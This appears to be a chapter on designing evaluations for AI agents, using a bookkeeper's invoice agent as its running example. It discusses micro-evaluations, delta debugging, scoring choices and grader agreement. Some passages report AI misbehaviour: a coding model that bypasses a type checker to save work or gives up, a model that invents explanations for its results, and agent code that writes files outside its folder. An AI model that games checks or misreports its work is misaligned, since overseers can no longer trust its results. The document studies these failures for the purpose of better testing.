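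A case can also test a single decision. Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend this for coding agents in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They describe teams that run large benchmarks, see the overall score move by a few points and cannot tell why. They propose using *behavioural evaluations* instead, each of which checks for one observable action, such as asking a question when a request is vague or running the validator after changing a build file. In their sample test, someone asks about the weather in Mountain View, California, and the agent passes if it calls its web search tool. An agent that searches and then misreports the temperature would also pass, because the test covers only the decision to look something up.

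Mullen and Gunderman's procedure starts from one recent mistake. The developer writes a strict check if the task has only one sensible approach, and checks the outcome if it has several. The developer then runs the tests in batches, because a single trial is too noisy to justify blocking a change. Mullen and Gunderman also suggest letting a model rewrite its own system prompt until a failing test passes, while using the other tests to check that the rewrite hasn't broken anything else. They don't report how much any of this improved Google's agents. For the bookkeeper, a similar test would give the agent an invoice with two different totals and check whether it writes to the supplier or makes an entry.

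To test a late step, the bookkeeper can start from a saved state in which the earlier steps are complete and correct. For example, the agent might receive the right figures and account number and only have to write the entry. If it does that reliably, the problem is in an earlier step. Developers can set up such tests with AGDebugger, which lets a person rewind a run, edit a step and continue, or with LangGraph, which saves checkpoints from which a run can branch. *DoVer* (2025), which mentions both tools, finds that small interventions of this kind often work but take a lot of manual labour. Shen and colleagues could exactly reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried, because the rest printed values that changed from one run to the next.

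Yang, writing as ezyang, distinguishes two ways of turning everyday programming work into tests. A *codebase task* starts from the whole project as it stood when the programmer made a request, and the agent redoes the entire job. The tester can run the finished code, but must first rebuild its environment, including the right versions of the software it depends on. A *transcript task* keeps only the conversation up to the critical point and has the model write the next reply. It takes much less setup because it doesn't need the project, but the tester can only inspect the new code, not run it. Yang's example is a model that keeps adding code to suppress error messages, which a program can detect in the text.

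A transcript task includes the earlier choices of the model that took part in the conversation, and another model might never have reached the same point. Yang therefore expects transcript tasks to work best for testing changes to a prompt, and expects this mismatch to be worst with models that reason at length before answering. A codebase task gives each model a fresh start, so it is better for comparing models. All this was partly speculation, as Yang was still working out how to build such tests. One obstacle was that most of the popular commercial coding tools hid the full prompt, so users couldn't save it.

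A recording also lets a developer rerun part of a run while keeping the rest fixed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. On replay, the developer chooses which of these to run again, and the program supplies the recorded output for the others. Chawla and Koul tried this on six constructed incidents, including an invoice sent in the wrong currency. Replaying every output could not test a repair, because the repaired tool never ran and the recorded mistake came back. When they replayed only the first model call and ran the tool live, the test failed the faulty tool and passed the repaired one in all six incidents.

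The incidents had three steps each and a simulated model, so they show that the mechanism works but not how well it would work with real agents. A case built from a single incident can also catch only the faults that its recorded input exposes. Chawla and Koul made 192 altered copies of the repaired tools, and their tests caught 51. Of the rest, 110 behaved just like the repaired tools on the recorded input, so no test built from the same recordings could have caught them. Suppose a tool should block payments of 1,000 euros or more, and the recorded payment was for 5,000. The test can't detect a faulty version that lets a payment of exactly 1,000 through.

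In a micro-evaluation, the model call would run live and the tool results would come from a recording of an earlier run. This works only while the model's tool calls stay close to those in the recording. If the model opens an attachment that the first model ignored, the recording has no result to return.

The bookkeeper decides to cut the posting job down to reading. The input is one email thread, saved as text with the contents of the invoice included. The model gets no mailbox and no accounting program, and has to return four fields:

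```
amount:        1240.00
currency:      EUR
due date:      2026-04-02
order number:  5531
```

Each field has its own check, so a failure immediately shows which one the model got wrong.

### Removing what does not affect the failure

Suppose the model gets three fields right but often gets the due date wrong. The invoice is dated 3 March and gives 30 days to pay, so payment is due on 2 April. In 14 of 20 trials, the model answers 15 March. The thread is long, and the bookkeeper wants to know what in it causes the error.

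Software engineers have a systematic method for this, called *delta debugging*. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* illustrates the need for it with the Mozilla web browser, whose developers had more than 370 unsimplified bug reports in July 1999 and offered a T-shirt to any volunteer who simplified 20. The published version, *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002), recommends making automatic simplification a standard part of automated testing.

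The method needs an input that produces the failure and a test that detects it. Call the input *c* and the number of parts in it |*c*|, where a part can be a character, a line or a paragraph.

1. Set *n* = 2.
2. Divide *c* into *n* pieces of about equal size and test each piece alone. If one still produces the failure, make it the new *c* and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, test *c* with each piece removed in turn. If the failure persists, make what remains the new *c*, reduce *n* by one (but not below 2) and return to step 2.
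4. Otherwise, if *n* is less than |*c*|, double *n*, up to a maximum of |*c*|, and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, stop.

Each test has three possible results: the failure appears, it doesn't, or the result is *unresolved*, for example because the shortened input no longer makes sense. The search ends with a *1-minimal* input, meaning that removing any single part makes the failure disappear. A smaller input may also fail, but finding the smallest with certainty would require testing nearly all of the 2^|*c*| possible combinations of parts.

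The search takes at most 2 log₂|*c*| tests in the best case and |*c*|² + 3|*c*| in the worst. For a web page of 896 lines that made Mozilla crash when printing, these formulas give about 20 and more than 800,000. The actual search took 57 tests to find the one line responsible. Another 82 tests reduced the 95 user actions before the crash to three.

Mozilla crashed every time, but the bookkeeper's model fails in only 70% of trials. With one trial per cut, the search would wrongly reject a good cut 30% of the time, or 70% of the time if the failure appeared in only 30% of trials. The bookkeeper therefore runs 20 trials for each shortened thread and keeps the cut only if the model answers 15 March in at least ten. That threshold should stay fixed during the search. If each cut only had to reproduce the failure about as often as the previous one, the failure rate could drop a little each time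 until it was close to zero.

The thread has eight parts: (1) a greeting, (2) a covering note, (3) an older message that gives 15 March as the due date of the *previous* invoice, (4) a price list, (5) the items on the new invoice, (6) its date and payment terms, (7) bank details and (8) a legal footer. Without part 6 there is no right answer, so the bookkeeper marks any such version unresolved and doesn't run it. That removes 8 of the 16 shortened threads that the method would test. With invented results, the others might go like this:

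| Parts in the thread | Trials answering 15 March | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 14 of 20 | starting point |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 of 20 | reject |
| 5, 6 | 0 of 20 | reject |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 15 of 20 | keep |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 13 of 20 | keep |
| 6 | 0 of 20 | reject |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1 of 20 | reject |
| 3, 5, 6 | 14 of 20 | keep |
| 3, 6 | 12 of 20 | keep |

The remaining task contains an old message that states a date and a new invoice whose due date the model has to work out. That suggests a cause, which the bookkeeper can test by printing "due 2 April" on the invoice and seeing whether the error goes away. The search involves trying many cuts, and one may be kept by luck, so the bookkeeper should also run a fresh batch of trials on the final version.

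The unresolved label is essential here. Without the payment terms, the model would probably answer 15 March every time, since it is the only date available. If the search counted that answer as the same failure, it would end on a case that no one could pass. Zeller had a similar problem when shortening random text that crashed a formatting program. When any crash counted, the search cut the text to two or three characters, but these triggered a different fault. Requiring the program to crash in the same place as before left more than 50 characters.

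In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used delta debugging to find the parts of a prompt that keep an answer *right*. They shortened the prompt's worked examples and kept a cut only if the model's output still matched on two different requests, then matched again on a rerun. They counted unstable results as unresolved. Across six models, each tested at two randomness settings, the cuts removed an average of 65% of the characters. But one rerun is a weak check, because a model that succeeds on 70% of attempts after a cut still has a 49% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

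The share of the prompt that could be cut varied from 38% to 87%, and how well the shortened prompts carried over to other models depended on which model they came from. Likewise, a thread the bookkeeper shortened by watching one model may not make another fail. Before using the shortened thread to compare models, the bookkeeper should also run the full thread on all of them.

Cutting can also go too far. Zeller's search reduced a 755-character program that crashed a compiler to 77 characters with no unnecessary spaces. That is ideal for someone repairing a compiler, but an email thread cut that far would no longer resemble real correspondence. The bookkeeper would do better to remove whole messages or paragraphs and stop while the thread still looks like something a supplier might send.

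### What the small case leaves out

The four-field case no longer tests whether the agent can find the email, match Halden Paper to account 4017, record the invoice number, notice a duplicate or leave old entries alone. The request for four fields also implies that there is an invoice to enter and that its details are clear, which the agent would have to decide for itself at work.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues that automatic grading limits benchmarks to tidy tasks with definite answers, and that the results don't carry over well to messy work. It suggests giving up some rigour and trying AI on tasks that people regularly do in their jobs.

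METR has tested part of this objection twice. In its *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent couldn't see the tests that the projects' developers had written for these tasks, and it passed them in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand, one per task, and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes.

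Only 4 of those 15 attempts passed the developers' tests, which makes the comparison less dramatic. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, while the original developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task. Both projects also had unusually high standards.

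The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was considerably stronger. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 tasks. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also included human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A model with 34% approval, for example, would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automatic ones on average, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

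The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed. Each model also had only one attempt and no feedback, which a human developer would normally get, and METR doesn't interpret the result as a fixed limit on what models can do. Much of the gap came from requirements that the tests didn't check, such as readable code, even though the tests covered complete changes. Cutting a task down for a micro-evaluation removes still more requirements, but whoever does it can at least write down which ones.

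Some requirements are hard to write down without spoiling the test. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?* (2026), Jonathan Gabor had GPT-5 mini build a minimal version of Git, a program that tracks changes to files. The result passed some simple tests, but it could also save and alter files outside the project's folder, which is dangerous. The instructions hadn't mentioned this, and by the usual standards of benchmark design, testing for it would be unfair unless they forbade it. Gabor objects that if the instructions point out every such trap, the test measures only whether a model can follow orders. A useful developer would have seen the danger without being told. A newer model, GPT-5.2-Codex, made the same mistake in three quarters of its runs, though there were only a handful.

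This conflicts with Bercovich's advice that instructions should be complete enough for anyone who follows them to pass. Both approaches are reasonable, because a public benchmark has to be fair to its contestants, while the bookkeeper only needs to know how the model will do at work. An unstated requirement is legitimate if any competent bookkeeper would meet it unprompted, which a second expert can confirm. Edward Yang (ezyang) made a similar choice with a task in which the model had to turn a terminal recording into plain-text frames. The model succeeded when given one extra instruction about when to start a new frame, but Yang left it out because a model shouldn't need it, in his view.

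A small case can even rank models in the wrong order. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes giving models a single prompt to write a program that plays the game Lost Cities, with 10 milliseconds per move. Anthropic's Opus did substantially better than OpenAI's GPT. Luu also directed both through the much longer job of building a player stronger than any human, and GPT seemed better at that. Opus kept inventing explanations for its results and needed more prodding to stay on track.

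The second half of that comparison is an impression rather than a count, and Luu warns that results vary a lot between runs. But a plausible reason for the reversal is that a single prompt tests only whether a model can write a first version of the program, while the project also involves working out why the tenth version plays badly. Similarly, a model that reads invoices perfectly could still be the wrong choice if most of the bookkeeper's trouble comes from suppliers who dispute what they have sent.

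### Keeping some whole jobs

The best reply to all this is to keep a few whole-job cases alongside the small ones. Mullen and Gunderman likewise describe their behavioural tests as complementary to end-to-end benchmarks. The bookkeeper might keep five cases: three ordinary invoices, a duplicate and an unclear one. Each starts from a copy of the mailbox and the ledger, and the agent has to do the whole job. The longer ledger check still applies to the ordinary invoices.

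Comparing results from the two sets can also show whether the small cases miss something. Suppose the agent scores 98% on the small cases for each of the six steps. If the steps were independent, it should complete about 0.98⁶, or 89%, of whole jobs. If it completes far fewer over many trials, the small cases are missing a source of failure, perhaps in how results pass from one step to the next. The bookkeeper then needs to add a small case for whatever is missing. If the agent completes more whole jobs than expected, it may be catching its own mistakes along the way.

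Whole jobs take a lot of work to grade, especially when success is hard to define. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a May 2026 LessWrong post, proposes collecting such *fuzzy* tasks as a by-product of ordinary work. Before starting a job, an engineer saves the project's state and notes the broad aim. After finishing, the engineer saves the solution. A language model then turns the rough aim into full instructions and a list of grading conditions, which the engineer checks. An agent attempts the job from the saved starting point. A judge model can grade the attempt, or the engineer can do so while the work is still fresh in their mind.

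The proposal's backers expect the engineer to grade each attempt in less than 5% of the time it took to make the task. At 5%, grading 20 attempts would take about as long as making the task. They have been experimenting with the method but report no results yet, and they concede that strategy documents and exploratory research would remain hard to grade.

Gabor's objection applies here too. An engineer who has finished a job knows where the traps were, and the full instructions may reveal them to the agent. The bookkeeper can avoid this by giving the agent only the note written before the job and using what was learned later only for grading. The note might read "work out what we owe Halden Paper for March", and only the grading conditions would mention that one of the three invoices in the thread replaced another.

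## Pass/fail verdicts compared with graded scores

A model reads the email thread from Halden Paper and returns the right amount, currency and order number but the wrong due date. The bookkeeper could record this as a fail, as 3 out of 4, or as a rating, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A tester has to decide whether to answer each question with yes or no or with a point on a scale, and how to combine the answers into a result for the whole case. Practitioners' debate over whether pass/fail verdicts or graded scores are better involves both decisions, but much of the evidence applies to only one of them.

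### Why many practitioners prefer yes or no

Husain and Shankar argue against rating scales in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025). Reviewers don't agree on what separates a 3 from a 4, and they often pick a middle value to avoid a hard decision. A yes/no question forces them to decide, and it is quicker because nobody has to debate which of two neighbouring numbers is right.

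Eugene Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, describes the same difficulty and adds that detailed written rules for each grade don't solve it. Managers sometimes ask for a scale so that they can move the pass mark later, for example from 3 to 4. In Yan's experience, they never do, and end up asking for a recommended pass mark and reporting the share of outputs that reach it. Yan therefore prefers to use pass/fail from the start, except for matters of taste, such as which of two summaries is more concise. For those, Yan has reviewers compare the two outputs and pick a winner or call a tie.

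This reasoning suits the bookkeeper's work, because someone must eventually either leave a ledger entry as it is or correct it, and a rating of 4 doesn't determine which.

Husain and Shankar also say that rating scales need larger samples to detect a difference, which is more doubtful. If reviewers rate accurately, the ratings follow a bell curve and the pass mark is in the middle, then comparing pass rates takes about 1.57 (π/2) times as many outputs as comparing average ratings to detect the same small improvement. Pass/fail verdicts could make up for this only if they were a good deal more consistent than ratings, which researchers can measure.

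### What the measurements show

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, tried both approaches on its customer-support chatbot. A *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output, answers a list of true/false questions about each chat, and the answers add up to a total score. Wu reports in *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* that this method was more consistent than a 1-to-10 scale, agreed better with human reviewers and took less work on the judge's instructions. Wu gives no figures for the comparison, so this is one team's experience.

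In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 12 judge models grade news summaries and conversational replies for qualities such as fluency and coherence. With G-Eval, a widely used method, each judge rated each quality on a short scale, usually 1 to 5 for the summaries and 1 to 3 for the replies. With CheckEval, each judge answered 20 to 35 yes/no questions about each quality, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" The researchers also converted the G-Eval ratings to pass/fail to see how much of any improvement came from the format alone.

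The table gives the agreement among the judges as *kappa*, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

| How the judges answered | Summaries | Conversation replies |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on a scale | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| The same ratings converted to pass/fail | 0.28 | 0.38 or 0.39, depending on the pass mark |
| 20 to 35 yes/no questions per quality | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Converting the ratings accounts for about a third of the gain on summaries and somewhat more on conversations. The rest seems to come from asking narrower questions. The comparison still puts the scale at a slight disadvantage, since it is easier to agree on whether words are spelled correctly than on how fluent a text is.

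The checklist also brought the judges' scores closer to human ratings, mainly for the weaker judges. On summaries, the average rank correlation with people's scores (1 means the same order from best to worst) rose from 0.40 to 0.48. For GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest judges in the study, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. All 12 models are old by now, and today's models may gain even less.

It is also unclear whether yes/no questions help human raters agree. Lee and colleagues report that people rating the same collection of summaries had earlier reached a kappa of about 0.7. When three people answered the checklist for one quality, relevance, they reached 0.53. The raters were different, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but they don't support the claim that people are more consistent with yes/no questions.

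BINEVAL, a similar method, writes the questions automatically. Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Judge*, have a model turn the instructions for a task into a list of requirements and each requirement into yes/no questions. A judge answers every question separately. The score for a quality *d* is then

*S*(*d*) = (questions about *d* answered yes) / (all questions about *d*).

NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions* reports that yes/no questions, with Claude as the judge, had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with human ratings on the same collection of summaries, the highest of the methods compared. G-Eval still did better on relevance, perhaps because relevance is hard to divide into separate questions. But the G-Eval scores came from GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the judge.

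UniEval, a method that asks one yes/no question per quality, did badly in the same study. When it ran on a weaker model, its verdicts on fluency barely correlated with people's ratings. A single yes/no question about something as broad as fluency can evidently be worse than a scale. CheckEval and BINEVAL both average their yes/no answers into a graded score, so their results support asking narrow questions but don't show that a case should get one all-or-nothing verdict.

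Other results on splitting are mixed. In a test on legal answers, *Thomson* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.35 between a judge's scale ratings and the scores of four legal experts. Checking each answer against criteria drawn from the correct answer closed most of the gap. *SESSE* (2026) used a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers. For capable judges, splitting the decision into small questions did not significantly change accuracy and took about 282 model calls per example, but it showed more clearly why an answer had lost.

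The best evidence for graded scales comes from studies of human raters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people rated text more consistently on fine-grained or continuous scales than on coarse or binary ones. In the paper's own experiment, 12 graduate students and six models scored 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale, where 1 means identical scores.

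The study compares ranges of numbers rather than coarse grades with fine ones, because raters could use fractions on every scale and had no yes/no option. The best range also varied between types of task. The students' average scores were very reliable on all three scales, at 0.94 or above. This is weak evidence against the complaint that people can't use scales consistently, because an average over 12 people is much steadier than one person's rating. By the standard conversion, a single student's reliability is about 0.65 on the 0-to-5 scale, and most micro-evaluations have a single reviewer.

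Judge models usually do at least as well with several narrow yes/no questions as with one broad rating. There is less evidence on human graders, and some of it favours scales. These findings don't matter much for the bookkeeper's four fields, because a program can compare each field with a stored answer, but they will matter for the agent's messages to suppliers.

### What a pass mark hides

Pass/fail grading gives every failed attempt the same score, however close it came to passing. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that identifies the customer's problem and verifies the customer's identity but fails to process the refund. That agent is much better than one that fails at the start, and Anthropic advises giving partial credit on tasks with several parts to show this difference. Without partial credit, a developer could spend weeks improving an agent from one correct step to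 three and still see a pass rate of zero.

Even a long checklist can miss differences in quality. Lee and colleagues found that yes/no questions about the use of supplied facts often gave uniformly low scores to the worst conversation replies, so they couldn't separate bad replies from terrible ones. Ratings separated them better. The researchers also expect yes/no questions to work poorly on long texts. The first half may be clear and the second half muddled, so neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to "Is it clear?"

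Pass/fail verdicts also hide differences between solutions that pass. Luu argues that for almost any real problem, two solutions can both pass a strict test of correctness while one is clearly better. For example, two programs may give the right answer at very different speeds. This matters most when agents work without supervision, because their work can keep passing the tests while getting worse in ways the tests don't measure.

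Luu also describes how pass/fail scoring affects rankings on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with roughly 100 tasks and four attempts at each. On most tasks, the best models either pass all four attempts or fail all four. Their order depends on the small group of tasks with mixed results, and replacing a few of those could change which model comes first.

However, finer scores don't necessarily vary less between runs. In one of Luu's own tests, models had to make a program run faster and were scored on the speed-up. Repeated runs of a single model at one setting had a standard deviation of 0.075. That is more than the 0.069 difference between the best and worst averages, 1.055 and 0.986, among all the OpenAI models and settings in that comparison.

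Whether a close answer deserves credit depends on the job. If the correct amount is 1,240 euros, 1,420 is closer than 9,000, but a bookkeeper has to correct either one. For a forecast of next month's sales, a closer answer is more useful, so a tester should record the size of the error.

### Several checks for each case

To track gradual progress, Husain and Shankar suggest listing five facts that an answer should contain and checking for each one, instead of rating its factual accuracy from 1 to 5. The yes/no checks add up to a graded result, such as four out of five facts. This removes much of the apparent conflict with Anthropic, whose advice on partial credit doesn't require choosing between a 3 and a 4 on a rating scale.

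The tester still has to decide how to combine the answers into a verdict. Anthropic mentions three options: every check must pass, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or a mix of the two. Weights are risky for work like the bookkeeper's, because a polite message and a correct date could make up for a wrong amount. They are also hard to choose well. When Lee and colleagues estimated weights for their questions from a fifth of the summary data, the weighted scores matched human ratings better for only two of the 12 judges.

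Yan's rule is that an output passes only if it passes on every dimension. The share of cases that manage this is the *pass-all rate*, and it can be much lower than the pass rates of the individual checks. If those rates are *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the pass-all rate *P* must lie in the range

1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₖ)] ≤ *P* ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ,

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative.

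Suppose a model reads 100 invoices and gets each of the four fields right on 95 of them, making 20 errors in total. If every error falls on a different invoice, 20 invoices contain a mistake and the pass-all rate is 80%. If the same five invoices are wrong in all four fields, the rate is 95%. If errors in the four fields are independent, the expected rate is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

The tester can't tell from the individual rates where in this range a model falls, and so has to count the cases with no errors. Errors may well cluster, since a model that reads last month's invoice by mistake could get the amount, the due date and the order number all wrong. Wu describes a similar effect at Instacart, where the judge sometimes fails a chat on several related criteria although the chat clearly fails only one. An average over the criteria then counts the same fault more than once, while a pass-all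 verdict counts it once.

The pass-all rate also depends on the number of checks. A model that passes each of 20 independent checks 95% of the time would pass all 20 only 36% of the time. A tester who adds a check to every case should regrade the old outputs before comparing them with new ones, or the model will seem to have got worse.

### Telling the model how its work will be scored

A scoring rule can affect a model's work if the model knows about it. An experiment from August 2026 tested this with Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a coding model. The model had to set up an automatic check on a small program and then save its changes. The check blocks the save if it finds type errors, which are places where the code may confuse one kind of data with another. The program already contained such errors, and the model had instructions to fix any that came up. It could fix them, bypass the check, or give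 up without saving.

The experimenters varied the number of errors and ran the model 100 times at each level. With 10 errors, it gave up in 58 runs, nearly always after trying some repairs. With 258 errors, it gave up in 76 runs, 71 of them without making any edits.

They then added a short note about grading to the version with 258 errors. In one group of 100 runs, they promised full credit for a save that passed the check and none for partial fixes. In the other, they promised credit in proportion to the share of errors fixed. The model received no actual reward in either group.

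| | All-or-nothing credit | Proportional credit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that began a repair confirmed by the type checker | 1 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Runs that saved by getting round the check | 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

Without any note, 2 of 100 runs had begun a confirmed repair, so mentioning grading didn't by itself cause the difference. The promise of partial credit made the model try more often. There was no sign that it changed how much the model cheated, though groups of 100 runs are too small to rule out a moderate change.

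None of the 41 runs finished the repair. The experiment limited each run to 100 steps, and 18 of the runs with proportional credit reached that limit while still fixing errors, so some might have finished with more steps. The limit doesn't explain why so many other runs gave up, because in the original version with 258 errors they typically quit after about 17 steps. The experiment also used only one task and one model, which doesn't reason at length before acting. Newer reasoning models may behave differently.

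The result shows why a tester should keep the scoring rule separate from what the model is told. Anyone can score finished runs by complete repairs or by errors fixed without changing the work, but announcing a rule beforehand changes the runs. The promise of partial credit did not help when only complete repairs counted, but it made a large difference to the number of errors fixed, with one run removing 257 of the 258.

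In a micro-evaluation, the model should therefore get the instructions it will get at work, with no mention of grading unless the real instructions mention it. If partial work is useful, those instructions can say so. The bookkeeper might give the agent a backlog of 200 invoices and tell it that every correct entry helps, even if it can't finish. Each invoice would still pass or fail, and the score for the backlog would be the share that passed.

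### Scoring the four invoice fields

The bookkeeper now has two models read 40 saved threads and then scores each field. Before looking at any results, the bookkeeper decides which errors should block a model from use. Yan similarly distinguishes guardrails, which a product must meet before release, from measures that a team hopes to keep improving.

A wrong amount or currency makes the firm pay the wrong sum, and a due date that is too late could lead to a late fee, so any of these errors blocks use. A due date that is too early only makes the firm pay sooner than it has to, and a wrong order number makes the invoice harder to find later. The firm can tolerate a few of these errors, though a firm that is short of cash might decide differently about early dates.

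With invented results, the scores might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount right | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Currency right | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Due date right | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Order number right | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average over the four fields | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| All four fields right | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| No blocking error | 39 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

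Model B has the higher average and the higher pass-all rate, but all four of its errors are wrong amounts. Six of model A's seven wrong dates are too early and one is too late, so model A makes only one blocking error. A difference of three invoices in 40 could be luck, but the bookkeeper has good reason not to choose model B on its pass-all rate alone.

The bookkeeper can also use the scores for individual fields to find a fix. Model A's main weakness is the due date, so the bookkeeper could ask it for the invoice date and payment terms instead and have the accounting program calculate the due date.

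## Checks that need judgement

The agent's messages to suppliers are harder to check than its ledger entries. Suppose Halden Paper sends an invoice without an order number, and the agent replies, "Thank you for your invoice. Some of the details are unclear. Could you please send a corrected version?" The message is polite and went to the right address, and the agent rightly left the ledger alone. But the supplier doesn't know what to correct and may well send the same invoice again.

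A program can't easily check tone, relevance, completeness or the soundness of advice, so someone has to read the output and decide whether it passes.

### How a yes/no question can hide disagreement

A pass/fail decision can still be subjective. If the question is "Is this a good message?", one bookkeeper might pass the reply above because it is courteous, and another might fail it because it is vague. If only one of them grades it, nobody notices that the question can be read in two ways.

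Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, measured this kind of disagreement on a task much like the bookkeeper's. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the last message in 50 health conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. Two clinicians, O and G, independently graded 50 of the replies. O passed 52% of them, G passed 70%, and they agreed on 74%. Those rates imply these counts:

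| | G passed | G failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| O passed | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| O failed | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Agreement of 74% sounds respectable, but two people who graded at random would also agree quite often. *Cohen's kappa* takes this into account. If *A* is the share of outputs on which the raters agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

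Here *A* = (24 + 13)/50 = 0.74. By chance, both clinicians would pass 0.52 × 0.70 of the replies and both would fail 0.48 × 0.30, so *C* = 0.508. Kappa is therefore 0.232/0.492, or 0.47. The clinicians achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

In 11 of the 13 disagreements in the table, G passed a reply that O failed. Careless mistakes would go both ways, so the main cause was probably that O had a stricter standard. G and O might settle many of these cases by discussing where to draw the line.

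Kappa can mislead when nearly every output gets the same verdict. If two raters each fail five messages out of 100, with no message failed by both, they agree on 90% of the messages but have a kappa slightly below zero. A tester should therefore also look at the table of the raters' verdicts and make sure the sample contains enough bad outputs.

In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan reports often seeing low agreement between people, with kappas of 0.2 to 0.3, and adds that tired reviewers can miss half of the defects. Agreement also depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared experts' verdicts with the majority vote of three judge models on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.97 for a criterion called "No Referral" but only 0.34 for one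 called "Embellishes". Raters can find a referral in the text, but they have to decide for themselves what counts as embellishing.

Sometimes the test case is the problem. Afrasyab found that seven of the 33 different shortened conversations behind the clinicians' sample were rewriting or administrative tasks, for which expressing uncertainty was the wrong standard. Four judge models all agreed on 88% of the replies where necessary information was missing, but on only 56% of the replies to the rewriting and administrative tasks. Likewise, the bookkeeper shouldn't grade whether a message names the missing details if the invoice was complete.

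### Standards that change during grading

Even a single reviewer may not have a fixed standard. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who work with language models use EvalGen, a tool that writes checks to match a user's grades and criteria. The model under test extracted names, such as those of companies, from 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria and graded the model's outputs with a thumbs up or down. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers called *criteria drift*.

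Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to pass those in which *most* items were proper nouns. Another participant, unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One person twice failed an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

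Drift affected checks written in code too. All the participants had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another wanted it to keep the name and drop the "#". The tool gave both the same program, which looked for the "#" character and so suited only the person who wanted to keep the name.

The study had nine participants and a task supplied by the researchers, so it can't show how common drift is or how far it goes. Drift also doesn't always improve the criteria. Relaxing "all" to "most" may correct an unrealistic rule, or it may lower the standard to what the model can manage, which raises the pass rate although the model is no better. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with their criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They tended to trust answers with many references,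 whether or not the references were real or relevant.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) shows a way to measure drift. Scientists rated research ideas in two waves, with some ideas repeated as controls. If a scientist's ratings of the controls had risen by half a point, for example, the researchers subtracted half a point from that scientist's second-wave ratings of AI-generated ideas. The bookkeeper can similarly mix ten old messages into each new batch and grade them again without looking at the earlier verdicts. If four of the ten change from fail to pass, the older pass rates are no longer comparable with the new ones.

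Drift is also a reason to let people see outputs before they finalise their criteria. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) follows a team building an educational chatbot. The developers showed experts the chatbot's outputs next to a judge model's ratings and asked whether the criteria captured anything meaningful. The experts identified where they disagreed with the judge. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that derives its criteria from outputs, but warns that deriving them this way isn't enough, because the rules must together cover every input.

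The bookkeeper's first rule is that *the message says what is missing*. The twentieth message asks for the missing order number, but also for bank details that are printed on the invoice. The bookkeeper doesn't want to bother suppliers with unnecessary requests, so changes the rule to *the message asks for exactly what is missing* and regrades the first 19 messages.

### One expert, several raters or a measurable stand-in

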